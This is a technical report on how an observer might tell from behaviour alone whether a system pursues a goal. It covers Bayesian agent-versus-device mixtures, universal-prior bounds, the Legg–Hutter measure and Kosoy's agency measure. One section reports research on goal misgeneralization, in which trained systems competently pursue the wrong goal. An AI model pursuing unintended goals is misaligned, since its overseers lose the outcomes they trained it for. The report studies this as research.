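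The posterior also changes as the triangle moves. From step 3 to step 19, the path is consistent with every balloon except the magenta one, and this becomes clearer when the triangle enters a corridor at step 10. After the triangle turns round, its destination is uncertain again until it passes the entrance to the middle corridor. From then on, the green balloon has nearly all the posterior weight.

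The switching prior did not combine well with the integral over ε, so the calculation for this path used an average over 50 fixed error rates between 0 and 1 instead. This approximation may get worse after a few hundred steps, according to the paper. On the other five paths, allowing switches made little difference.

### How much depends on the observer's choices

The fifth path is the clearest evidence that the answer depends on the choice of hypotheses. For the same moves by the triangle, one change to the agent mixture shifts the odds from a trillion to one for a device to 700 trillion to one for an agent. The change is reasonable, but an observer who hadn't thought of it would have been confident, wrongly, that the triangle was a device.

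The device mixture matters just as much. In an example worked out here, the triangle moves right ten times along a bare corridor, with one balloon further ahead and the other three behind it. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The device mixture gives it 1/286, even though "keep going right" is about as simple as a device can be. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent after ten moves, and 44 to 1 after thirty. The same comparison would also favour an agent for a falling stone with a balloon underneath it.

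This happens because the device mixture gives no extra weight to simple rules. It has to learn the probabilities of four moves from scratch in each context, whereas the agent mixture only has to learn the target balloon and the error rate. If the device mixture put a tenth of its weight on "keep going", the odds after ten moves would favour a device by more than 4 to 1. So in this experiment, a preference for agents can mean either that the behaviour is easier to describe by its goal or only that the device mixture gave too little weight to an obvious rule.

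Agents are also given more information than devices in this set-up. Each agent hypothesis includes, without any penalty, a correct map of the grid, the triangle's position on it and the shortest routes to the balloon, while a device sees only one cell. The general theory allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn, but the experiments don't use this. If the triangle headed for the place where a balloon used to be, the model would treat its moves as a long run of unrelated mistakes. Random errors don't represent false beliefs well, because a false belief produces the same error repeatedly.

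Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand, which excludes utility functions tailor-made to fit any given behaviour. The experiments therefore don't show that the method works when such functions are allowed. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that covers every computable device and utility function, weighted by program length, but did not test it. They leave open how well the posteriors match human judgement.

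Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove part of the hand-picking by counting every accessible square as a possible goal in a grid experiment that Orseau ran for them. They wanted to separate two ways a trained system can fail in a new situation. It may stop doing anything sensible, or it may competently pursue the wrong thing, which they call goal misgeneralization. For example, a system trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the end of a level runs to the end and ignores the coin once it lies elsewhere. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward combined with behaviour that the agent mixture predicts better than the device mixture does.

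They compare four kinds of path:

| Path | Device mixture | Agent mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar maze, fixed start and goal | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, but the system goes to its old position | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, and a system that memorised one route gets lost | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| System finds the goal from any start | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

As intended, the method separates the two failures by counting a system as an agent if it heads directly for the wrong square but not if it is lost.

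The first row matters more for the general question. In the familiar maze, a system that has memorised one sequence of moves behaves exactly like one that could find the goal from anywhere, so the posterior is 0.9999 for both. The difference shows only when the starting point changes. *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents by how they would respond to changes in their circumstances, makes a similar point with a rock in a pipe. The rock may happen to be the perfect size for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. An observer who has seen only one pipe can't tell this from the rock's behaviour.

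A supporter of the Bayesian method can answer that this is a shortage of data, not a flaw in the formula. More varied observations would lower the posterior, as they did for the lost system. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which variations to try, and a posterior of 0.9999 does not indicate whether the decisive one is missing.

Langosco and colleagues also say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made up of several agents doesn't fit naturally into either class.

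Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and their probability subjective, and they say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Abel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that every measurement of agency has to be relative to a reference frame. But the relativity here is limited, because two observers who agree on the devices, goals, weights and environment must arrive at the same posterior, and anyone can check their arithmetic. They still lack a reason to prefer one list of devices and goals to another. The universal prior is the obvious candidate, since it leaves out no computable device and gives "keep going right" a large weight for its short description. But the devices it includes also cover every program that works out the shortest route to a balloon and follows it.

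## Does comparing goals with programs still work under a universal prior?

Under a universal prior, programs that pursue a goal count as devices too, whatever the goal. Orseau and colleagues briefly mention that the devices then include an "interpreter" for all agents, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. They don't calculate how this affects the posterior probability of an agent. The bounds and toy numbers below are this report's own, except where a source is cited.

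### An upper limit on evidence for an agent

Suppose that a program of c bits turns any utility function into the policy that pursues it. The program reads a description of u, plans, and outputs the probabilities that π_u gives to the next action. Its length c is the interpreter constant. Putting this program in front of a description of u with length ℓ(u) makes a device of c + ℓ(u) bits, whose predictions match those of the agent hypothesis exactly. The agent mixture gives u a weight of 2^−ℓ(u), and the device mixture gives the copy 2^−c times as much. Every utility function has such a copy, so

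M_d(y | x) ≥ Σ 2^−(c + ℓ(u)) · π_u(y | x) = 2^−c · M_g(y | x).

This is another case of domination, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states for any machine that runs on random bits. Here the machine is the interpreter, and the random bits encode the goal.

The odds for an agent, M_g / M_d, therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the behaviour lasts. If c = 20, the limit is 1,048,576 to 1, and with equal priors the posterior never exceeds about 0.999999.

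As an example of the limit, suppose agents never make mistakes and a 10-bit goal predicts every move. The best device without a planner is a 5-bit coin toss between two moves. With c = 20, the interpreter's copy of the goal takes 30 bits.

| Moves observed | Odds for an agent |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 15 | 1,023 to 1 |
| 25 | 524,288 to 1 |
| 35 | 1,047,553 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,048,576 to 1 |

At first the coin toss makes up nearly all of the device mixture, but it loses one bit of weight per move. After 25 moves, its weight has fallen to that of the copy, which predicts every move as well as the goal does. More moves hardly change the odds after that.

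For the triangle that changed its goal midway, the odds favored an agent by 700 trillion to 1, or about 49 bits. With a universal device mixture and c = 20, no path could produce odds that high in favor of an agent.

### Obedience as a goal

A goal can also encode a device's behavior. For a deterministic device d that always outputs an action, the utility function u_d gives 1 at each step where the latest action is the one d prescribes, and 0 otherwise. This is a step-by-step version of U_π. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still follow d from now on, so the action d prescribes is the only best action at every step. A program for u_d consists of a program for d plus a fixed number c′ of bits that compare actions.

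The error model gives a run of T steps a probability of 1/(T + 1) if every action was the only best one. If M_d contains only deterministic devices, adding up the copies gives

M_g(y | x) ≥ 2^−c′ · M_d(y | x) / (T + 1).

The factor T + 1 comes from the unknown error rate. The agent mixture has to learn from the run that the system makes no mistakes, which adds about 10 bits over 1,000 steps and 20 over a million.

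Devices that randomise are harder to copy. Suppose a device has two possible actions and chooses one of them with probability 0.9 on odd steps and 0.7 on even steps. The agent model has a single error rate for the whole run. If the goal is to take the more likely action, the best error rate is 0.2, and the agent hypothesis needs about 0.047 more bits per step than the device hypothesis to encode the actions, or 47 bits over 1,000 steps. A utility function that prescribes the exact run, including the random choices, removes most of this gap, because specifying those choices takes about as many bits as encoding them with the device's probabilities.

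### How much room is left

If we ignore the share of M_d that comes from randomising devices, the two bounds limit the odds. With c = c′ = 20 and 1,000 steps, the odds lie between about a million to one in favour of an agent and a billion to one in favour of a device. A posterior within this wide range can still be informative, but the range's width reflects how many bits it takes to write a planner and a comparison of actions, which are not properties of the system under observation.

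The error model creates a further problem. Every factor in its formula is at most 1, so no run of T steps has a probability above 1/(T + 1) under any goal, or under M_g as a whole. A deterministic device d keeps its full weight of 2^−ℓ(d) as long as it predicts correctly. If d describes a system, the odds in favor of an agent are therefore at most 2^ℓ(d)/(T + 1), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

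This includes systems that pursue a goal perfectly. If a 20-bit planner and a 10-bit goal predict every move, the odds come to favour a device within about a billion moves, because the model of agents always predicts an eventual error. One repair is to reserve part of the prior, say half, for an error rate of exactly zero. This replaces the factor T + 1 in the lower bound with a one-bit penalty, so a perfect agent keeps the evidence in its favour.

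The constants depend on the universal machine. Given any universal machine, we can build another that checks the first bit of each program. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the rest as an ordinary program. If it is 1, the machine treats the rest as a utility function and runs a planner on it. This machine is also universal, but its interpreter constant is 1, so the odds for an agent never exceed 2 to 1 and the posterior never exceeds two thirds, whatever the system does.

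A more ordinary machine would probably have an interpreter constant well above 20. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) put the constants between programming languages at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with 8-bit computers, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes. With four possible moves, blind guessing loses only 2 bits per move, so an interpreter constant of 10,000 bits could not limit the odds before about 5,000 moves. All six balloon paths are far shorter than that. The collapse therefore happens only in long runs, and how long they must be depends on the machine.

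### Agents that no program can imitate

The upper limit holds only if π_u is computable, which depends on the agent's beliefs and planning method as well as its goal. If the utility function and the environment are computable, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, because later utility counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything more than 100 steps ahead changes the value by less than 0.0003. But a program can't always confirm that two actions have exactly the same value, which is necessary for the error model to divide the probability between them. Treating nearly equal values as equal avoids this problem.

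AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, does not know its environment and plans with a universal prior over all computable environments. Orseau and colleagues say that putting a universal prior on the reward functions as well would amount to "inverting" AIXI, or inferring such an agent's goal from its actions. But no program computes AIXI's policy, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

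In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) shows how far AIXI's beliefs are from being computable. A program can approximate the universal prior of a sequence from below, because each newly found program that outputs the sequence adds weight. But a prediction is the ratio of two such weights, which can rise or fall as both grow, and Sterkenburg proves that these predictions can't be approximated from below. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one, and nothing indicates when they are close.

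AIXI-like agents therefore have no interpreter among the computable devices, and the argument for the upper limit fails. A device can still memorise the run. With four possible moves, this takes 2 bits per move plus a small overhead, so the evidence for an agent can't exceed roughly 2T bits after T moves. It may stay far below that, because if an AIXI-like agent settles into a habit that a short program describes, the device mixture comes to predict the habit and the evidence stops growing.

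Letting devices consult a sufficiently powerful oracle, a hypothetical source of answers to uncomputable questions, would make the interpreter possible again. But if the agents were then given a universal prior over environments that use the same oracle, devices could once more not compute them. Sterkenburg notes that the conflict between being universal for a class and belonging to it recurs at every level of such a hierarchy. Whether the odds have a limit thus depends on whether the observer grants agents more computing power than devices, and is little guide to whether the behaviour has a goal.

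The lower bound depends less on the agent's beliefs. An agent that values obeying d can tell, without knowing anything about its surroundings, that obeying serves its goal, unless it expects obedience to end the run early.

### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the universal prior over devices with a speed prior, which also penalises long running times. In a simple version, a program of length ℓ bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^−ℓ / t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding a bit does. The interpreter is still among the devices, but the time it spends planning now lowers its weight.

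How much the speed prior penalizes a planner depends on how hard the planning is. The shortest route to the blue balloon is 36 moves long, so a planner that checks every sequence of that length has to go through 4^36 of them, which adds a penalty of at least 72 bits. A planner that starts at the balloon and marks each cell with its distance might need only a thousand operations on a small grid, for a penalty of about 10 bits. The speed prior therefore leaves much more room for evidence when the goal is hard to plan for, but changes little when planning is easy.

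It also creates an imbalance. An agent hypothesis includes the best actions without a penalty for the calculation that finds them, which uses the Bellman equation given earlier for the value of an action. Orseau and colleagues warn that this penalizes devices too heavily, so everything may look like an agent.

The obedience goals show how this happens. Suppose a deterministic device d runs for t steps in total while it produces T actions. Its weight is 2^−ℓ(d) / t. The goal of obeying d contains the same program but pays nothing for running it, so its contribution to M_g is at least 2^−(ℓ(d) + c′) / (T + 1). The odds for obedience over the device itself are

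t / (2^c′ · (T + 1)).

A device that rereads its whole record before every action needs about T²/2 steps to take T actions. Unless a faster program produces the same behaviour, the odds with c′ = 20 favour the agent after about two million actions, even though the device has not become more goal-directed.

Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by lowering the agents' prior weight, for example by giving a utility function the weight 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u). A 10-bit goal then loses another 10 bits, whereas the goal of obeying a 1,000-bit device loses another 1,020. Obedience to a 100-bit device would be the better explanation only if the device spent more than 2^140 steps on each action, so for practical purposes the change removes the false agents.

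The correction penalises every long goal, including those a system really does pursue. If such a goal takes 500 bits to describe, the correction raises the evidence needed by 500 bits. The factor of 2 also has no derivation. Orseau and colleagues offer it as an example and do not test it. A factor of 1.5 or 3 would also penalise copies more than short goals, but would give different posteriors.

Penalizing agents for their planning time too would bring back the limit of about 2^c to 1, because the interpreter's copy of an agent plans in the same way and takes about as long, so both would receive nearly the same time penalty. The comparison can separate agents from programs that imitate them only if it exempts agents from some penalty, and someone has to decide how much. Kosoy's measure avoids this problem by comparing a goal with the policies that serve it equally well instead of with a mixture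 of all devices.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and bad priors

A universal prior can also weight environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for a measure of intelligence that would apply to any machine, including one that can't understand instructions. They took their approach from tests on animals, which learn what the task is from rewards such as food. Intelligence, on their definition, is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the form that Leike and Hutter use, the measure is

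Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν.

V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, scaled between 0 and 1. The weight w_ν can be 2^−K(ν), so an environment whose shortest description is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest description is 20 bits long. AIXI has the highest possible score if its beliefs and the measure use the same universal machine.

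Changing the machine changes the bound on the number of prediction errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI or for the measure, and they construct two universal priors that make AIXI perform badly.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions, 0 and 1. A modified universal machine requires every environment program to begin with m extra bits. At each step it reads one of these bits and, if the bit is 1, sends the environment the action the agent didn't choose. All strings of extra bits have the same weight, so the environment in effect receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, which makes them all optimal. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, because it has no programs of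 m bits or fewer and has to be rebuilt for each lifetime.

The *dogmatic prior* needs less contrivance. Choose any computable policy π and any universal mixture of environments ξ. Build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, it switches to a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

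The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal, because it gives some weight to every computable environment. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Any departure from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), since only the ξ part can give any reward afterwards. If ε = 0.01, departing is worth less than 0.01, and the agent follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It may be giving up a reward close to 1, but it never learns this because it never departs from π.

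Leike and Hutter derive several results about the measure from such priors:

- AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close as one likes to the minimum on a fixed version of the measure.
- For any AIXI, some other machine defines a version of the measure on which it scores at most ε while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε.
- Every computable policy, including "do nothing", comes within ε of the maximum on some version.

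Which policies count as intelligent therefore depends on the machine.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion uses no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when all computable environments are allowed, so it can't distinguish between them. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. Another environment replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π there. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program has to store only one history and one action.

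Like U_π and the obedience goals, the proof uses a reward made to fit the policy. The dogmatic prior shows that penalising long descriptions, which was supposed to prevent this, can fail because a suitable machine can give a custom-made environment a short description.

Leike and Hutter don't discuss how to infer goals, but this report applies their result to that problem because it matters for anyone who assumes AIXI-like agents. An agent that wants the magenta balloon would run in circles, as the triangle does, if it believed that leaving the circle would put the balloon out of reach forever and that circling had some small chance of bringing it. Some universal prior supplies these beliefs. An observer who attributes that prior to the triangle can explain its circling as the pursuit of a balloon, and no observation of the circling will contradict the explanation.

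These results have limits. An agent that cares only about the next reward can't be deterred by threats about later ones, and AIXI with such a short horizon does succeed at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, since an agent that never tries an action never corrects its beliefs about it. Forced exploration helps, but it can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

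### Are some universal machines better than others?

One response is to exclude the strange machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that an acceptable machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but they point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The requirement may not even exclude the dogmatic prior. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary one. To run the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs roughly enough extra bits to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, which is a small number if π is as simple as "do nothing".

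Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. According to Leike and Hutter, he imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with short simulations more likely than long ones, and looked for a distribution over machines that these moves would leave unchanged. Such a stationary distribution could have served as a neutral weighting of the machines, but Müller found that none exists.

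Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that if every universal machine has positive weight in the average, the result is an ordinary universal prior. Conversely, every universal prior is such an average for some choice of weights. Choosing the weights is therefore as open a problem as choosing the machine.

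Bauwens and colleagues ask whether a stricter definition of a universal machine would exclude any complexity functions. Kolmogorov required a machine to be optimal, meaning that its shortest descriptions are never longer than another machine's by more than a constant. Solomonoff required more. For every other machine, there must be a fixed prefix that, when added to the start of programs, makes the universal machine behave exactly like that machine. Some optimal machines don't meet this requirement, such as one that accepts only programs of even length. Bauwens and colleagues prove that the stricter definition still excludes no complexity functions in the standard cases, because for any optimal machine, another machine meets Solomonoff's requirement and gives each string exactly the same complexity as the first does. A few conditional versions of the question remain open.

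Many theorems about Kolmogorov complexity hold for every optimal machine because bounded changes in complexity don't affect them. But the odds for an agent contain the interpreter constant as an exponent, so they depend on the choice of machine. Bauwens and colleagues quote Leonid Levin's warning that the arbitrariness in expressions of this kind has to stay within tens of bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits. A difference of 100 bits multiplies the limit on the odds by about 10^30.

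Several people have proposed specific machines. John Tromp's, based on combinatory logic, has a universal program of only 425 bits. But Bauwens and colleagues report that apparently nobody else found an essential use for the machines of Levin and Gregory Chaitin. They also see no practical hope of using one complexity function as a formal standard for statistical proof in court. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), however, suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice. People could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them with interpreters. Agreeing on a machine would make posteriors comparable between observers, but it would not be evidence that the machine's interpreter constant is the right one.

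Two defenses of the universal prior can't be combined. The standard answer to its dependence on the machine is that the predictions almost surely converge with enough data, and the answer to its being uncomputable is that programs can approximate it. Sterkenburg explains the conflict with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and output a bit to which it gave at most one half. Repeating this produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

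Every computable approximation therefore rules out some computable sequences, and different approximations can rule out different ones. If one rules out a sequence that another considers possible, they may never agree, and seeing the same data can even increase their disagreement. Guaranteed convergence therefore requires a prior that nobody can use. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences would restore the guarantee for usable priors, but this means assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur.

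Convergence would not settle whether a system is an agent or a device anyway, because it concerns only predictions of the next move (the argument is worked out here). Once the agent mixture and the device mixture predict the next move equally well, observing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. In the example with the 10-bit goal, an observer whose machine has an interpreter constant of 20 ends up with a posterior of 0.999999 for an agent, while an observer whose machine has planning built in can never go above two thirds. Further behaviour will not bring their posteriors together, because both observers already predict every further move almost perfectly.

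## How much simpler than the behaviour must the goal be?

Kosoy considers all the policies that serve a goal equally well and measures how much more complex than the goal they have to be. She wanted to find out whether we can tell from a policy's behaviour, with no information about its inner workings, that it is goal-directed and what its goals are.

Kosoy argues that the criterion cannot be optimality for some utility function U and some belief ζ about the environment, because every policy meets that condition. A utility function like U_π or a dogmatic belief is enough to make any policy optimal.

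Her next step is to limit the length of the descriptions of U and ζ. But description length depends on the universal machine up to a constant, so a fixed limit of, say, 500 bits means little. A sharp definition needs a gap that can grow without bound, with the policy far more complex than the goal and belief that justify it. Description length alone seems to rule out such a gap, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy. If a program can carry out that instruction, then

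K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + constant.

The constant is the length of a planner, as in the previous section. Perfect play at Go, for example, can be described briefly by the rules of the game and an instruction to search every possible continuation, though no computer could finish that search. Kosoy's first solution therefore counted computation as well as length, so that a goal explains a policy only if pursuing the goal takes a lot of computation that a short description leaves out.

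### Five costs of a policy

Kosoy represents a policy in two stages. A program P runs once on a fixed universal machine and outputs a circuit R. At every later step, the circuit takes the latest observation and the system's internal state, which is one of a finite set S, and gives probabilities for the next action and the next state. Running P is like training a system, and running R is like using the trained system. This gives five costs:

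- the length of P in bits
- the computing time of the policy, measured by the size of R
- the computing space of the policy, which is the depth of R or log |S|, whichever is larger
- the time that P takes to run
- the memory that P uses.

The measure C is a weighted sum of the five, with each of the two times replaced by its logarithm. Kosoy suggests giving program length a weight of 1 but does not specify the other weights, some of which may be zero.

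The logarithms put searching for an answer and storing it on the same scale. Trying every string of n bits takes about 2^n steps, which has a base-2 logarithm of n. If the logarithm of running time has a weight of 1, finding an n-bit answer by brute force therefore adds about as much to the total as writing the answer into the program.

The same measure applies to environments and utility functions. For a utility function, P outputs a discount factor, a circuit that updates a state after each action and observation, and a circuit that gives the reward in each state. Weighting each environment in proportion to 2^−C produces a standard belief ζ₀, which is similar to the universal prior but also penalises heavy computation.

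### The bounded definition

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a belief ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with

E[U | π′, ζ] ≥ E[U | π, ζ]

also satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

The score g(π) is the largest g for which this holds. It equals the lowest C among policies that do at least as well as π, minus the C of the goal and the C of the belief, maximized over all goals and beliefs. Kosoy notes that, for a fixed U and ζ, this is essentially optimization power with policies as the outcomes and 2^−C as their weights.

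The score uses the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well as π, rather than the complexity of π itself, so useless complexity doesn't count. Suppose someone adds a thousand random quirks to a chess program without improving its play. The program becomes more complex, but the original still does as well, so the quirks add nothing to the score under the goal of winning.

The score also has a lower bound close to zero (worked out here). If U gives every history the same utility, all policies do equally well, and both the simplest policy and this U take only a few bits to describe. A thermostat scores near this bound because its rule is about as short as any description of its goal.

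### What a dogmatic belief costs

D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the standard belief ζ₀ from the belief ζ ascribed to the policy. Kosoy writes both beliefs as weighted averages of the same collection of environments and takes the divergence between the two sets of weights, using whichever collection makes it smallest. The divergence is zero if ζ is the standard belief, and infinite if ζ rules out anything that the standard belief allows, so a belief that does this cannot give a finite score.

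Kosoy says this term measures the complexity of the belief and ensures that the belief is not dogmatic. Encoding a policy in the belief should then gain nothing, because the belief would be as complex as the policy.

The formula does not seem to achieve this. The argument and numbers here are this report's own. If ζ keeps a share ε of its weight on ζ₀, the divergence is at most log₂(1/ε), wherever the rest of the weight goes. A ζ with 99% of its weight on some strange environment and 1% on ζ₀ therefore has a divergence of less than 7 bits, even if that environment takes a million bits to describe. Suppose a policy copies its first 1,000 actions from a record of coin tosses. Let ζ put 99% of its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the actions match the record, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. Let U be the average reward over the 1,000 steps, and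 suppose U takes 50 bits to describe.

The policy earns at least 0.99. Another policy that departs from the record after t actions earns at most 0.99 × t/1,000 + 0.01, so it must match at least the first 990 actions to earn as much. Describing 990 coin tosses takes about 990 bits. The original policy's score is therefore at least about 990 − 50 − 7 = 933, even though it only repeats recorded coin tosses.

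The false score comes from the direction of the divergence, which penalises a belief for giving too little weight to environments that the standard belief includes, but not for adding a complicated one. The reverse divergence, D_KL(ζ ‖ ζ₀), would be nearly 1,000 bits here and would remove the false score. Kosoy's later version avoids the problem by including the description of the belief directly.

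### Finding a string or storing it

A goal about hashes shows how computing time creates the gap (this example is also worked out here). A hash function scrambles any input into a string of digits that looks random. Let U be 1 if the hash of the system's first output ends in n zeros, and 0 otherwise. Checking an input is quick, but finding one that works takes about 2^n tries if the hash function has no weakness, because only one input in 2^n works.

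Take n = 200 and suppose that U costs 110 bits, including the description of the hash function. Nothing depends on the environment, so ζ can be the standard belief, which costs nothing. A policy can succeed in two ways:

- It can store a suitable input. The first one in order has about 200 binary digits, so this costs about 200 bits.
- It can search. The time for 2^200 tries costs 200 bits at a price of 1, and the program also has to contain the test for a suitable input, which costs another 110.

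The cheapest successful policy costs 200 bits, so

g = 200 − 110 = 90.

Compressing the stored answer is unlikely to help. Fewer than 2^190 programs are shorter than 190 bits, and each has a 1 in 2^200 chance of printing a suitable input, so the chance that any of them does is below 1 in 1,000. The absence of a faster search is an assumption, since nobody knows how to prove that a hash function has no shortcut.

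The score depends on the penalty for P's running time. This table sets every other penalty to zero, except the one for program length, and omits the few bits for the search loop.

| Price of log time | Cost of searching | Cost of storing | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 200 | 90 |
| 1 | 310 | 200 | 90 |

In the first row, computing time carries no penalty and the gap disappears, as it does for description length alone. Above a penalty of 0.45, storing the answer is penalized less than searching for it, so raising the penalty further has no effect. This fits Kosoy's claim that higher penalties can lower a policy's score by at most a constant.

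A machine that searches through 2^200 inputs has the same policy as one that prints a string its maker typed in, so both score 90. The same holds if the maker guessed the string by luck. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour is hard to find, but not that the system itself found it. Anyone who thinks that an optimizer has to search will count this as a failure of the measure, although Kosoy set out to judge behaviour alone.

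Kosoy later qualified how behavioural the measure is. In an extended setting, the agent can run programs on a computer, and its policy covers which programs it runs as well as its actions in the world. A machine that used this computer to search for an answer would have a different policy from one that recited the answer. Kosoy compares this part of the policy to an agent's conscious thoughts.

### The version without computing limits

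Kosoy at first believed that the definition had to account for computing resources, then corrected herself. Describing a policy as "the optimal policy for U and ζ" limits its complexity only if a program can compute the policy from that description. If ζ is the universal prior, there may be no such program, as with AIXI, which is uncomputable.

The unbounded definition therefore uses Kolmogorov complexity K in place of C, and Solomonoff's universal prior as ζ₀. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a revised form called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

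g(π) = the largest value, over all U and M, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum covers all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. M can be any universal machine, and the belief is M's universal prior. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the machine together. If no goal and machine attain a largest value, g is the limit the values approach.

The revision removes the false score of the policy that recites coin tosses. Describing a machine whose prior puts 99% of its weight on one particular record of 1,000 tosses takes about 1,000 bits, which cancels out the policy's complexity.

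A computable policy π always has a finite score. The minimum is taken over policies that do at least as well as π, including π itself, so the score is at most about K(π). An infinite score, which Kosoy calls perfect goal-directedness, therefore requires an uncomputable policy. She reads g(π) as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

A perfect policy must also be optimal for its goal. If some other policy did better, a program could also do better by imitating that policy for long enough, since the distant future counts for little. That program has a finite length, so the score for this goal and belief would also be finite. AIXI has a perfect score.

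Kosoy also states that there are computable policies with arbitrarily high scores, almost all of whose description contributes to their agency. One way to see this (worked out here) is to choose a goal U for which no computable policy is optimal. For any n, some longer program then has higher expected utility than every policy of at most n bits. Let π be the shortest such program. Any policy that matches π also beats every policy of at most n bits, so it is at least as long as π. The score of π is therefore at least K(π) − K(U, M), and K(π) is greater than n.

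A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposed that a short program could find such policies by testing every candidate and copying the best, if the candidates run on machines with a limited number of states. Kosoy replied that no program can perform this test because it involves the universal prior. A program could approximate the results if it contained enough digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops, but those digits would add to its length.

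The hash search scores about zero on the unbounded measure under this goal, as in the first row of the table, because the searching program is only a few bits longer than the description of U. Under this measure, the difficulty has to come from an uncertain environment, and it has to continue without end for the score to be infinite. If utility depends on a fixed number of steps, a finite table can list the best action for every possible history. Kosoy notes that the optimal policy then has finite complexity, which limits g.

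### Strong optimizers with short programs

Another commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that the unbounded measure can give a low score to a very capable optimizer. Consider a program that approximates AIXI for some goal Û and gets better as a number n increases. Its length is the length of the general method, say B bits, plus the descriptions of Û and n. A huge n can have a short description. The Ackermann function A(k, k), for example, grows so fast that its value at k = 4 is far too large to write out in digits, yet specifying k takes only about log₂ k bits. Setting n = A(k, k) gives a policy with

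K(π) ≤ B + K(Û) + log₂ k.

Under the goal Û, this policy scores at most B + log₂ k. For example, if the method takes 300 bits and k is 1,024 (both invented numbers), the score is at most 310 bits, even though the program plans with more computing power than any physical machine could have.

A different goal might still give a higher score, so the commenter considers two cases. If the other goal is at most B bits simpler than Û, the score is at most 2B + log₂ k. If it is more than B bits simpler, the commenter assumes the same method, aimed directly at the other goal, would serve it at least as well as π does, so the score is at most B + log₂ k. The commenter says this assumption need not always hold and the argument is not a proof, but it would be odd if the measure worked only because of exceptions to the assumption.

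Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said it was why she expected the unbounded measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to take computing resources into account, as C does. The program in the example would then be penalized for its enormous running time, unless a policy that needed less computation performed equally well.

The argument also shows that g should not be read as a measure of success. If two policies pursue the same goal, the better one never scores lower for that goal, because fewer policies match its performance. But the score rises only when matching that performance takes a longer program, so a very large improvement can add only a few bits.

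### Does the universal machine still matter?

Kosoy claims that changing the universal machine changes g by at most a constant. For the 2023 formula, this is because K(π′) and K(U, M) each change by at most a constant, and the belief is not tied to the reference machine, since the formula considers the priors of all universal machines. An infinite score stays infinite, so the choice of machine does not affect which policies are perfectly goal-directed. She contrasts this with the Legg–Hutter measure, where the choice of machine can give AIXI a low score.

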